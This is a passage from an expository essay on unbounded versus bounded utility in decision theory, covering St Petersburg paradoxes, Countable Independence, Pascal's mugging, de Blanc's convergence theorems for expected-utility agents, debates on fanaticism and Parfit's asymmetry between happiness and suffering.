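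Other replies limit which acts people have to rank. Wakker blames the contradiction on Savage's requirement that people rank every act, and shows that the other postulates are compatible with unbounded utility without it. His theorem covers acts with finite expected utility, including those whose utility is normally distributed and so has no upper or lower limit. It adds a condition, truncation-continuity, under which a preference for one act over another survives if we put a high enough cap on the first act's good outcomes, or a low enough floor under the second act's bad ones.

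Toulet had already weakened the ranking requirement in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986), though Wakker notes that her paper left open how to treat utility unbounded both above and below. Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms by starting with acts that have finitely many outcomes and admitting others only as limits of these. All preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms also satisfy Kennaway's, but the new axioms allow unbounded utility too.

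Restricting the acts works equally well for gains and losses. Whether it is legitimate depends on whether people can be sure they will never face a lottery like G or H. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying, because no bank could cover the prizes. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the offer has infinite expected utility if there is any positive probability that it is genuine. Jeffrey's argument doesn't carry over directly to H, because causing harm doesn't require a bank. But both lotteries would be ruled out if only finitely many outcomes were possible, since utility would then have a highest and a lowest value.

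Ignorance alone can also produce a lottery like H. Suppose nobody knows the minimum for beauty in the world that starts at x = y = 3, where true utility is happiness plus beauty. If the minimum is −2^n with probability 1/2^n, an optimizer that maximizes happiness brings true utility to about 4.3 − 2^n, so the expected value of true utility is minus infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of someone switching on the optimizer would then be worse than any disaster that was certain to happen.

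If the minimum is −2^n with probability 3/4^n instead, the expected value of beauty's minimum is −3. Expected true utility is then about 1.3, compared with 6 for leaving the world alone, so ordinary expected utility can rank the optimizer as the worse choice. True utility is x + y in both cases, and only the probabilities differ. Someone who keeps unbounded utility and relies on a restricted set of acts is therefore claiming that the probabilities of extreme outcomes always fall fast enough to keep expected utility finite.

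### A gamble better than every one of its outcomes

G is also better than everything it could lead to, which gives a separate argument that doesn't rely on continuity. The philosopher James Joyce called this property absurd for people who value wagers only as a means to winning something. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs show in *Infinite Prospects* (2020) how it leads to bad decisions.

Their character Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate, identical game and to add $100. The ride there costs $50, so Lin expects to come out $50 ahead and sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for the stranger's ticket has already landed heads on the fourth flip, so that ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite amount, so she refuses the swap and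 goes home with the same ticket and $50 less than if she had never left. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid.

Lin can lose money even if she predicts her own change of mind. Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which the stranger comes to her, reveals the result of her own ticket and then offers his for $100. She now thinks this is a bad deal, but she would accept it whatever the result. So she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have attended for free and declined the offer.

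The trip to Long Beach has a negative version, in which each ticket commits its holder to a game of losses. Lin again sets off to swap tickets for $100, but this time she learns the result of her own ticket. Whatever the loss is, it is finite, so she prefers it to an unresolved game that is worse than every finite loss. She keeps her ticket and again goes home $50 poorer.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into finitely or infinitely many cases, each with positive probability. If a person likes B at least as much as A in every case, they should like B at least as much overall, and if they also strictly prefer B in at least one case, they should strictly prefer it overall. Lin would prefer the stranger's unresolved ticket whatever the result of her own, and her own unresolved ticket whatever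 the result of the stranger's, so by the principle she should strictly prefer each ticket to the other.

When probabilities are given, the principle becomes one about mixtures, and Russell and Isaacs call it Countable Independence. It rules out every lottery that is better than all of its outcomes. Suppose a lottery X is better than each of its outcomes x₁, x₂, and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on. X is a mixture of those outcomes, but it is also a mixture of copies of itself with the same probabilities. Each copy is better than the corresponding outcome, so by Countable Independence the mixture of copies is better than the mixture of outcomes. Both mixtures are X, so X would be better than itself. By the same argument, a lottery that is worse than each of its outcomes, as H is, would be worse than itself.

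Some philosophers reject the kind of reasoning used to show that Lin is irrational. On their view, rationality applies to each choice separately, and a person can choose rationally every time and still end up worse off. Russell and Isaacs answer that this view would equally undermine the usual case for Savage's original sure-thing principle, which covers finitely many cases and is accepted by most decision theorists. Their reply is effective against anyone whose reason for accepting the finite principle is that it prevents losses like Lin's. It is weaker against someone who thinks the infinite principle has its own drawback, because it forbids preferences that seem perfectly coherent.

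Russell and Isaacs take that worry seriously. In their example, Methuselah says that for any probability, however small, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would rather have that chance of them than a dollar. They see nothing wrong with his preferences, yet those preferences allow someone to construct a lottery like G. Russell and Isaacs admit they are not sure what to think.

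In the dissertation *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) keeps unbounded utility and as many of the standard principles as possible. Goodsell proves that the countable sure-thing principle is inconsistent in this setting and that the dissertation's own axioms are consistent. This approach is open to people who think harms can grow without limit, as well as to people who think benefits can.

Countable Independence also doesn't quite require bounded utility. It forbids an infinite sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline, or each is at least twice as bad. In an example from Russell and Isaacs, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and she prefers any increase in the chance of the aquarium, however small, to any increase in the chance of the park. No assignment of real numbers represents her preferences,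 and she violates continuity because every mixture of the aquarium and home beats the park. But she satisfies Countable Independence, because with only three outcomes no sequence of lotteries can keep doubling in this way.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that preferences satisfying Countable Independence can always be represented by sequences of bounded numbers. Two sequences are compared by their first numbers, then by their second numbers if the first are equal, and so on. Someone with such preferences could always minimize the probability of human extinction and use everything else only to break ties. For this person, extinction is infinitely worse than any other harm. So the argument against lotteries like H shows that harms can't keep doubling forever, but not that every harm is only finitely worse than every other.

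### Contradictions without a utility function

The arguments about Lin assume that she can compare any two options. A related proof drops that assumption and doesn't require preferences to be transitive either. It has three premises, given here for harms:

1. Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. There is an endless sequence of harms, each more than twice as bad as the last. That is, a person would rather suffer any one of them for certain than flip a coin between the next one and the status quo. They would also rather have the status quo for certain than flip a coin between it and the first harm.
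3. If each lottery in one list is better than the corresponding lottery in another, mixing the first list is better than mixing the second with the same probabilities, even if the lists are infinite.

Let L be a lottery with a 1/2 chance of the status quo, a 1/4 chance of the first harm, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. We can also describe L as a 1/2 chance of a coin flip between the status quo and the first harm, a 1/4 chance of a coin flip between the status quo and the second harm, and so on. Each outcome has the same probability under both descriptions. By the second premise, every item in the first description is better than the corresponding coin flip in the second. By the third premise, L is then better than L, which contradicts the first premise. Reversing all the preferences gives the proof for benefits.

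Leaving some lotteries unranked therefore does not solve the problem by itself. A person who accepts the second premise has to reject the third or refuse to consider lotteries like L.

They might reject it by treating all infinitely bad lotteries as equally bad. The third premise would then fail, but they could keep a weaker principle: if B is at least as good as A in every case, B is at least as good overall. Oddly, this principle makes facing H for certain at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of it, because whatever harm H turns out to bring is finite, and so better than a one-in-a-million chance of facing H afresh. People who think utility has no lower bound must therefore give up the weaker principle, exclude lotteries like H, or accept that there is no benefit in cutting the risk of H from certainty to one in a million. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of G is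 no worse than having G for certain.

If utility is unbounded in both directions, an even weaker principle leads to a contradiction. In one such coin game, the utility is 1 if heads first comes on flip 1, −3 if on flip 2, 9 if on flip 3, −27 if on flip 4 and so on, each −3 times the last. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If the flips are grouped as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, the expected utilities given that heads first comes within each group are −1/3, −3, −27 and so on, so every group is worse than the status quo at 0. If flip 1 is instead left by itself and the rest are grouped as 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the expected utilities are 1, 1, 9, 81 and so on, so every group is at least as good as an outcome with a utility of 1.

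The principle here is that a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as some fixed outcome is itself at least as good as that outcome, and likewise for "at most as good". The game is therefore no better than 0 by the first grouping and at least as good as 1 by the second. If preferences are transitive, 0 is at least as good as 1. Each group contains only two outcomes, so the contradiction comes entirely from combining infinitely many ordinary lotteries.

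This last contradiction requires both unlimited gains and unlimited losses. Someone whose utility is bounded above but unbounded below avoids the contradiction, because a lottery can then have an expected utility of minus infinity but never an undefined one. The earlier arguments about H and L still apply to that person.

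## Pascal's mugging and the price of bounding utility

People who think utility is unbounded can avoid much of the trouble with the St Petersburg game by declining to rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. That restriction doesn't help against a single finite prize so large that it outweighs its tiny probability. Philosophers call such an offer Pascal's mugging, because if utility is unbounded, the victim seemingly should hand over the money. A bound on utility can prevent this, but it also leads to some strange choices in other cases.

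### The mugger's offer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes. The number 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, a formal method that assigns each hypothesis a probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the probability. But a short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that reasoned this way might let such threats override everything else in its calculations.

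In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger approaches Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies belief in God. Bostrom's Pascal has unbounded utility and considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000. He values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the probability that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at 10^−16. The mugger then promises 10^18 happy days in return for the wallet. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

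The mugger's offer has one prize and a finite expected utility, so it doesn't violate the continuity axiom. Pascal would refuse the same prize at a low enough probability. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugging is still a deeper problem than the St Petersburg game. A casino needs a coin and a convincing amount of money to offer the game, while the mugger needs only some chance of telling the truth. He could also make a standing offer to everyone, at any time.

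### When a bound defeats the mugger

A bound on utility limits how much the mugger's offer can be worth. Let the utility of x extra happy days be M(1 − exp(−x/M)). This is close to x when x is much smaller than M, and it never exceeds M. The wallet is still worth about 1. The table shows what Pascal should expect from the same offer for different values of M.

| Upper bound M | Utility of 10^18 happy days | Expected gain from paying |
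|---|---|---|
| none | 10^18 | 99 |
| 10^17 | almost 10^17 | about 9 |
| 1 million | 1 million | about −1 |

With a bound of 1 million, which corresponds to about 2,700 years of happy life at full value, the prize adds only 10^−10 to expected utility, so Pascal keeps his wallet and no larger promise can change his mind. With a bound of 10^17, he still pays, because the mugger can succeed whenever the bound is above 10^16, the utility of the wallet divided by the probability that the mugger keeps his promise. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, likewise notes that a bounded utility function recommends paying if the bound is high enough. The St Petersburg arguments for bounding utility don't guarantee a bound low enough for Pascal to refuse.

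Now suppose the mugger threatens 10^18 days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good. Pascal thinks there is a 10^−16 chance that the mugger will carry out the threat if he refuses, and none if he pays. Refusing loses 100 in expected utility, compared with 1 for paying. An upper bound makes no difference, because the threat involves no good outcomes. A lower bound justifies refusing only if it is above −10^16. If utility never falls below −1 million, the expected loss from refusing is only 10^−10. If the bound is −10^17, the expected loss is about 10, and Pascal should pay.

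Utility functions that satisfy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition have no lower bound, so an agent with such a function needs an answer to this threat other than bounded utility.

### Expected utility over all computable hypotheses

An agent that considers enough hypotheses will consider extreme ones even if no mugger suggests them. Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that for some agents of this kind, expected utility exists only if utility is bounded.

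In the setting of de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is an unknown function that takes a natural number as input and returns another as output. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its utility depends on the output. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
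2. There is a computable floor under these probabilities. Given a program for a hypothesis, a computer can calculate a positive number that the probability of the hypothesis is never below.
3. Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of trying k is the sum of probability times utility over all hypotheses. De Blanc proves that this sum does not converge under these assumptions. Every computable utility function meets the computability requirement in the third assumption, so its expected utilities converge if and only if it is bounded.

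The proof uses a function B that grows too fast for any computer to calculate. With all programs listed in order, B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for input k, leaving out programs that never halt. For every computable function f, B(j) exceeds f(j) for infinitely many j. Otherwise, someone could write a program whose output for k was larger than every output from the programs up to and including itself, which is impossible.

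For each j, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all past results and under which k leads to a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value. A computer can carry out this construction, so by the second assumption each hypothesis's probability has a positive lower bound that can be computed from j. For infinitely many j, B(j) is at least the reciprocal of this bound, so the corresponding term in the sum has an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

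In the earlier example of an unknown minimum for beauty, expected utility was finite as long as the probabilities of very low minima fell quickly enough. De Blanc's assumptions rule out such a fast decline, because they make the agent give too much probability to hypotheses that are simple to describe and have enormous consequences.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly, and considered good and bad outcomes separately. If utility is unbounded above in a way that a computer can detect, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. An upper bound alone therefore doesn't let such an agent choose between policies by their expected utility.

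The later paper assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends rather than about the people themselves. He suggests that the agent could consider fewer hypotheses or have a utility function that no computer can calculate, but thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. People don't assign probabilities to all computable functions, so the theorem applies to them only to the extent that they aspire to that kind of open-mindedness.

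### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory that forbids extreme long shots, such as paying the mugger, must recommend something else that seems unreasonable. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives her 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

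Each trade looked excellent, but together they exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death. A theory is reckless if, for any sure good and any positive probability, it ranks that probability of some large enough finite payoff above the sure good. Such a theory ranks a ticket like the last above the first. A theory is timid if it sometimes ranks a payoff above a slightly less probable one, no matter how much larger the less probable payoff is. A theory could also rank each ticket above the one before it without ranking the last above the first, but it must then give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

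The same choice arises for any theory about uncertain payoffs. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight reduction in its probability. Repeating this trade finitely many times can take the probability from certainty to any positive value, and transitivity then implies that the final long shot is better than the original sure thing. The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options (timidity, favoring such long shots, and giving up transitivity) deeply unattractive, though they say little about the third.

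Under expected utility theory, a theory is timid exactly when utility is bounded above. If the woman's utility is bounded at 1 million, as in the mugging example, she accepts five trades and refuses the sixth, preferring a 99.5% chance of 100,000 happy years to a 99.4% chance of a million. If the bound is 10^17, she stops after sixteen trades. So even a bound high enough that Pascal hands over his wallet makes her refuse nearly all of the devil's offers.

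### What an upper bound costs

One might defend the woman's refusal by arguing that even a slight reduction in the chance of 100,000 happy years is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the possible loss is small. A raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 when it fails. Each later version saves ten times as many people as the last when it works and one fewer when it fails. The thousandth version saves 10^1,003 people with probability 0.099, and nobody when it fails.

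Each modification seems clearly worth making. But a timid theory that holds that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number must either reject at least one modification or give up transitivity. If it rejects one, it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing one life as more important than a 99 times greater chance of saving ten times as many people.

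An upper bound also makes the value of helping people depend on lives that nobody can affect. Suppose utility is 1 − exp(−L/1,000,000), where L is the number of happy people who ever live, and that a distant galaxy is equally likely to have 100 million inhabitants or none. One project would create 10^20 people here, but only if the galaxy is inhabited. Another would create 100 million people, but it works only if the galaxy is empty, and its overall chance of success is one in 10 trillion. The first project would create a trillion times as many people and is 5 trillion times as likely to succeed. Yet it adds about 2 × 10^−44 to expected utility, compared with 10^−13 for the second, because the distant galaxy's inhabitants would already have brought utility almost to its limit.

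The objection matters for true utility only if people care about distant lives in the same way as nearby ones. If utility covers only the years of one person's life, distant galaxies don't affect it. But Beckstead and Thomas think the underlying problem is that the value of a benefit can depend so heavily on things the choice doesn't change, even nearby ones.

Bounded utility can also lead to extreme caution at ordinary probabilities. In another of their examples, a fair coin determines whether someone gets 10^10 years of happy life or an hour of misery. A second gamble gives 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years already brings utility close enough to its limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra years. Reliable intuitions about 10^80 years are hard to form, but the same is true of the mugger's promises.

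When utility measures the total well-being of a population, bounding it can favor choices that are worse for everyone. Kosonen proves that bounded theories combined with total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total well-being, sometimes rank one prospect above another even though it is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose each of a million people can have 10 units of well-being for certain, or a single coin flip can give all of them either 21 units or none. If a prospect's value to each person is their expected well-being, the coin flip is better for everyone, since it gives each person 10.5 units on average. But if social utility is 1 − exp(−W/10,000,000), where W is total well-being, the certain option has an expected social utility of 0.63 and the coin flip 0.44.

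### The long shots that remain

Besides having these drawbacks, a bound doesn't always stop tiny probabilities from controlling decisions. It does when the alternative to a long shot is a guaranteed outcome that is good enough, but in other choices it can cause tiny probabilities to control the decision.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that past generations also lived well, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would help everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. With bounded utility, the second policy may be better, because help matters much more if the world as a whole has gone badly.

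Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers choices in which an action slightly raises the probability of a good outcome that is already fairly likely. Examples include voting and working to reduce the risk of human extinction. Bounded utility doesn't generally prevent these small increases in probability from outweighing a certain benefit.

For example, suppose someone whose utility is bounded at 1 million happy days expects to live for another 20 million days, or about 55,000 years, but has a one-in-a-million chance of dying today. They can either have one extra happy day whatever happens or reduce their chance of dying today by one in a billion. A person who maximized the expected number of happy days would take the extra day, since the reduction in risk is worth only 0.02 days. With bounded utility, the extra day adds about 0.000001 to expected utility and the reduction in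 risk adds 0.001. The person therefore gives up a certain extra day to reduce their risk of dying by one in a billion, because the bound makes the extra day nearly worthless if they survive.

Tarsney also proves that no reasonable theory can refuse all such trades. Suppose someone always prefers a certain extra year of happy life to a 1/1,000 chance of any improvement, however large. There are 1,000 equally likely states, and the person has 1,001 happy years in each. The first change adds a year to every state and removes 1,001 years from one of them. The person approves, because the removal affects a probability of only 1/1,000. They approve 999 more changes for the same reason, each removing 1,001 years from a different state. Every state has then gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so the changes they approved leave them certainly worse off, with 1,000 happy years instead of 1,001.

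The proof assumes that preferences don't form a cycle, that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain, and that every outcome could be better. Ordinary bounded utility is compatible with all three assumptions, so anyone who maximizes it must accept some of the trades its supporters may have hoped to avoid.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed the St Petersburg game, suggested in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this view in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting. It works whether the mugger makes promises or threats, as long as the probability that he is telling the truth is below the threshold for being treated as zero.

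The simplest version fails when every possible outcome has a probability below the threshold. If a person will live between 0 and 1 year, with all lengths equally likely, the probability of any exact length is zero. The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Ten happy years can be described as one outcome with a 50% probability, or as a vast number of slightly different lives, each of which is very unlikely.

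Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. Each end has the same fixed probability, so it no longer matters how finely one describes the outcomes. But near the threshold this view is more extreme than a bound on utility. It implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. It also still favors some long shots above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value is unbounded, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of some finite prize is better.

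Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities are also vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1 in a million and prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a billion people to saving one person for certain. Now suppose this gamble is the prize in a draw they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. Before the draw, their chance of saving a billion people is 1 in 10 million, so they ignore it and pay a small fee to change the prize to saving one person. If they win, the gamble again offers a 1 in 1,000 chance, so they pay another fee to switch back. Whether they win or lose, they have paid for an outcome they could have had for free. They could avoid this by resolving in advance not to switch back, but after winning they would have to turn down the option they then prefer.

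### Lower probabilities and many muggers

Some people accept that small probabilities matter but deny that the mugger's offer is probable enough to justify paying him. Kosonen reports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that the probability of someone controlling the fate of n people should shrink in proportion to n, because many people can't all control one another's existence. If the probability always shrinks as fast as the size of the claim grows, de Blanc's second assumption is false and his theorem doesn't apply. Hanson's argument is less convincing when the mugger promises to extend only the victim's own life, since it's not so surprising for a person to have great influence over their own future.

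Hiller and Hasan reply to the mugging without changing utility or the rules of expected utility theory. They argue that Pascal should also consider what might happen if he refuses. For example, another stranger might reward him for refusing with the same 10^18 happy days. The mugger mentions one remote possibility and leaves out others that are just as likely. Hiller and Hasan argue that these possibilities cancel out, so Pascal should decide on ordinary grounds and keep his wallet. They add that someone with unlimited powers would have little reason to rob people, so the mugging is evidence against the mugger's claim.

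For an unbounded utility function, though, the cancellation has to be exact. If paying makes the reward more likely by even one part in 10^30, a promise of more than 10^30 happy days is enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2007. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other. That seems right for a stranger's unsupported claims, but much less clear when there is some evidence about which action helps.

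Hiller and Hasan accept this limit to their argument. They don't think people should ignore the slight chance that a car journey will worsen the effects of climate change, because driving is more likely to do harm than good. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) constructs a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny effects that everyday actions may have on it. The many-muggers reply works against this mugging only if those effects are as likely to be good as bad.

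### Accepting the long shots

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues instead that people should accept the long shots. Fanaticism is his name for what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. His opening example is a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or on a project with a tiny chance of producing enormous value.

Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. People who reject it must turn down attractive trades, and must either rank pairs of lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Often they must also fail to rank lotteries as they know they would if they learned more.

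Kosonen gives a related argument that doesn't rely on expected utility theory. Compare one happy life for certain with a 2% chance of 99 happy lives. Suppose that a distant planet will have no people in exactly the cases where the long shot would succeed. Otherwise it will have between 1 and 98 people, with a 1% probability for each number. The combined totals for the two planets are then as follows:

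| Choice here | Total of 1 | Each total from 2 to 98 | Total of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% chance of 99 lives | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The long shot is at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach every total from 2 to 99, so it is better by stochastic dominance, a principle that even many critics of expected utility theory accept. If people on the distant planet shouldn't affect the choice, the long shot is also better without them. The same result holds for any positive probability, however small, with a large enough prize and a long enough list of possible populations.

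Beckstead and Thomas point out that accepting this conclusion leads to further trouble, because a reckless person will normally prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. They imagine a civilization that has the resources to build a utopia and is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If it were reckless, it would probably spend nearly all of those resources on a search for infinite value that will never succeed.

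Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) gives the most detailed answer to the argument from distant lives. It shows that the argument's two principles contradict each other when lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2^n happy lives if heads first comes up on flip n. Lotteries X and Y both depend on the same extra coin flip. X creates one happy life if the extra coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice the number in W if it lands tails. Y does the same with heads and tails reversed.

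X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. W always creates half as many lives as X and Y combined, and it is better than either by stochastic dominance. If distant lives don't affect what is better here, and lives here don't affect what is better far away, then W here with a copy of W far away must be better than X here with Y far away. But the two combinations create the same total number of lives in every case.

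Wilkinson's own argument relies on a different principle, that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned about some question, it is no better now. Russell shows that this principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, because a fanatic must consider some gambles better than every one of their possible outcomes. Restricting the principles, for instance to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, can revive the arguments, but Russell asks what could justify ignoring distant lives only in those cases. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and his objection doesn't remove the counterintuitive results of bounded utility.

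*On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024) continued the debate in *Ethics*, where Wilkinson's article had appeared. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a narrower version of fanaticism that covers only rescues and is compatible with some ways of ignoring small probabilities. Tarsney prefers a middle position, on which rationality allows people to have no preference between some long shots and safer options. This position does not require people to pay the mugger, but it gives them less guidance about what to do when he asks.

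People who are unsure which of these views is right may not be able to stay neutral. Suppose that each theory they find at all plausible has its own utility function, that they maximize expected utility themselves, and that they prefer an option whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and one ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, their utility function must then be a weighted sum:

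u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because all the weights are positive, the sum is normally unbounded if any one of the functions is, however small that function's weight. Someone who is 99% confident that utility has a bound would therefore still have to pay the mugger if he promised enough. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also concludes, in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, that fanaticism prevails under moral uncertainty.

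One response is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. This keeps the bound but ignores every other theory, even one that is almost as plausible. Without some such response, the formula applies to harms as well, so a small weight on a theory that puts no limit on how bad things can get is normally enough to remove the lower bound from the whole sum.

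## Utility with an upper bound but no lower bound

The arguments for an upper bound on utility don't depend on the arguments for a lower one, so a person can accept the first and reject the second. On this view, there is a limit to how good things can be, but they could always get much worse. Some philosophers arrive at this view by thinking about suffering, and economists often assume it when they choose a formula for risk aversion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also applies to utility of this shape.

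### A limit on happiness but not on suffering

If the value of a population is the total well-being in it, a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and looked for a theory that avoids it. One way to do so is to limit how much value extra happiness can add during any period, such as a century. This requires the value added by each extra happy life to shrink fast enough. If successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2, but if they add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it grows without limit. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested in 1983 that an extra person matters more in a small population than in a large one, which allows a limit of this kind.

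Parfit then asks whether suffering could have a similar limit. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer equally intense agony for fifty years minus a day. Hell Two is surely worse, since it contains almost a million times as much suffering. But if extra suffering stopped mattering beyond some total, and the agony of a few people had already reached it, the other victims in Hell Two would not make it any worse. Parfit finds such a limit much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks that one more person in agony is always just as bad, however many others are already suffering.

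Some writers go further and give happiness little or no weight. Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. Other philosophers developed this remark into negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimize suffering. Utility is then the negative of total suffering, so it reaches its maximum of 0 when nobody suffers and can fall without limit as suffering increases. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism has a similar upper limit, because it holds that pleasure is never better than a contented state without cravings.

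A focus on suffering doesn't by itself remove the lower bound. Richard Ryder's painism does not add up the pains of different individuals and gives priority to whoever suffers most. If there is a limit to how much one individual can suffer, this view has a worst case, however many victims there are. Parfit's judgment about the two Hells, by contrast, depends on adding up suffering across people.

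### The Absurd Conclusion

Parfit shows that limiting the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering leads to what he calls the Ridiculous Conclusion, that a large enough population of people much happier than we are must be worse than ten billion people with ordinary lives. Even excellent lives contain some intense suffering, and as the population grows, the added suffering still counts in full after extra happiness has stopped adding value.

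He avoids it by distinguishing suffering in lives worth living, where other things in the same life make up for it, from suffering in lives not worth living. Adding a life worth living then does no harm, even if it includes some suffering. Only additional suffering in lives not worth living makes a growing population worse.

Suppose one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living, while the others have far better lives than most people today. Let each group of ten billion contain one unit of uncompensated suffering, and let the happiness of n groups living in the same century be worth 100(1 − 1/2^n), which never exceeds 100. A century with one group is worth 50 − 1 = 49, so 1,000 groups living one per century have a total value of 49,000. If all 1,000 live in the same century, on different planets, their happiness is worth just under 100 and their suffering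 counts for −1,000, so the total is about −900.

The same people live the same lives in both cases, yet one outcome is very good and the other very bad. This is the Absurd Conclusion, and Parfit says he cannot believe it. He therefore gives up the asymmetry. He can't accept a limit on the badness of suffering, so he removes the limit on the value of happiness.

Timing matters because the limit on happiness resets each century. A single limit for all of history would treat the two outcomes alike, but both would be bad. The 1,000 groups would be worth about −900 however they were spread over time, so a long enough future would be worse than no future at all, even with only one miserable person in every ten billion. That is still hard to accept, and changing when the limit resets would not help, because harm has no limit and can always grow to exceed the good.

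Removing the limit on happiness brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, so Parfit considers two further ways of avoiding it. One gives no value to extra lives below a certain quality, even if they are worth living. The other holds that no number of mediocre lives could be as valuable as one blissful life. Both have weaker versions of the same problems. For example, if everyone else's life is just below the level at which extra lives begin to count, one miserable person in ten billion is again enough to make the future worse than nothing. Parfit's argument shows that the asymmetry has serious problems, but he ends the chapter without a theory that he finds satisfactory.

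### Risk-seeking among terrible outcomes

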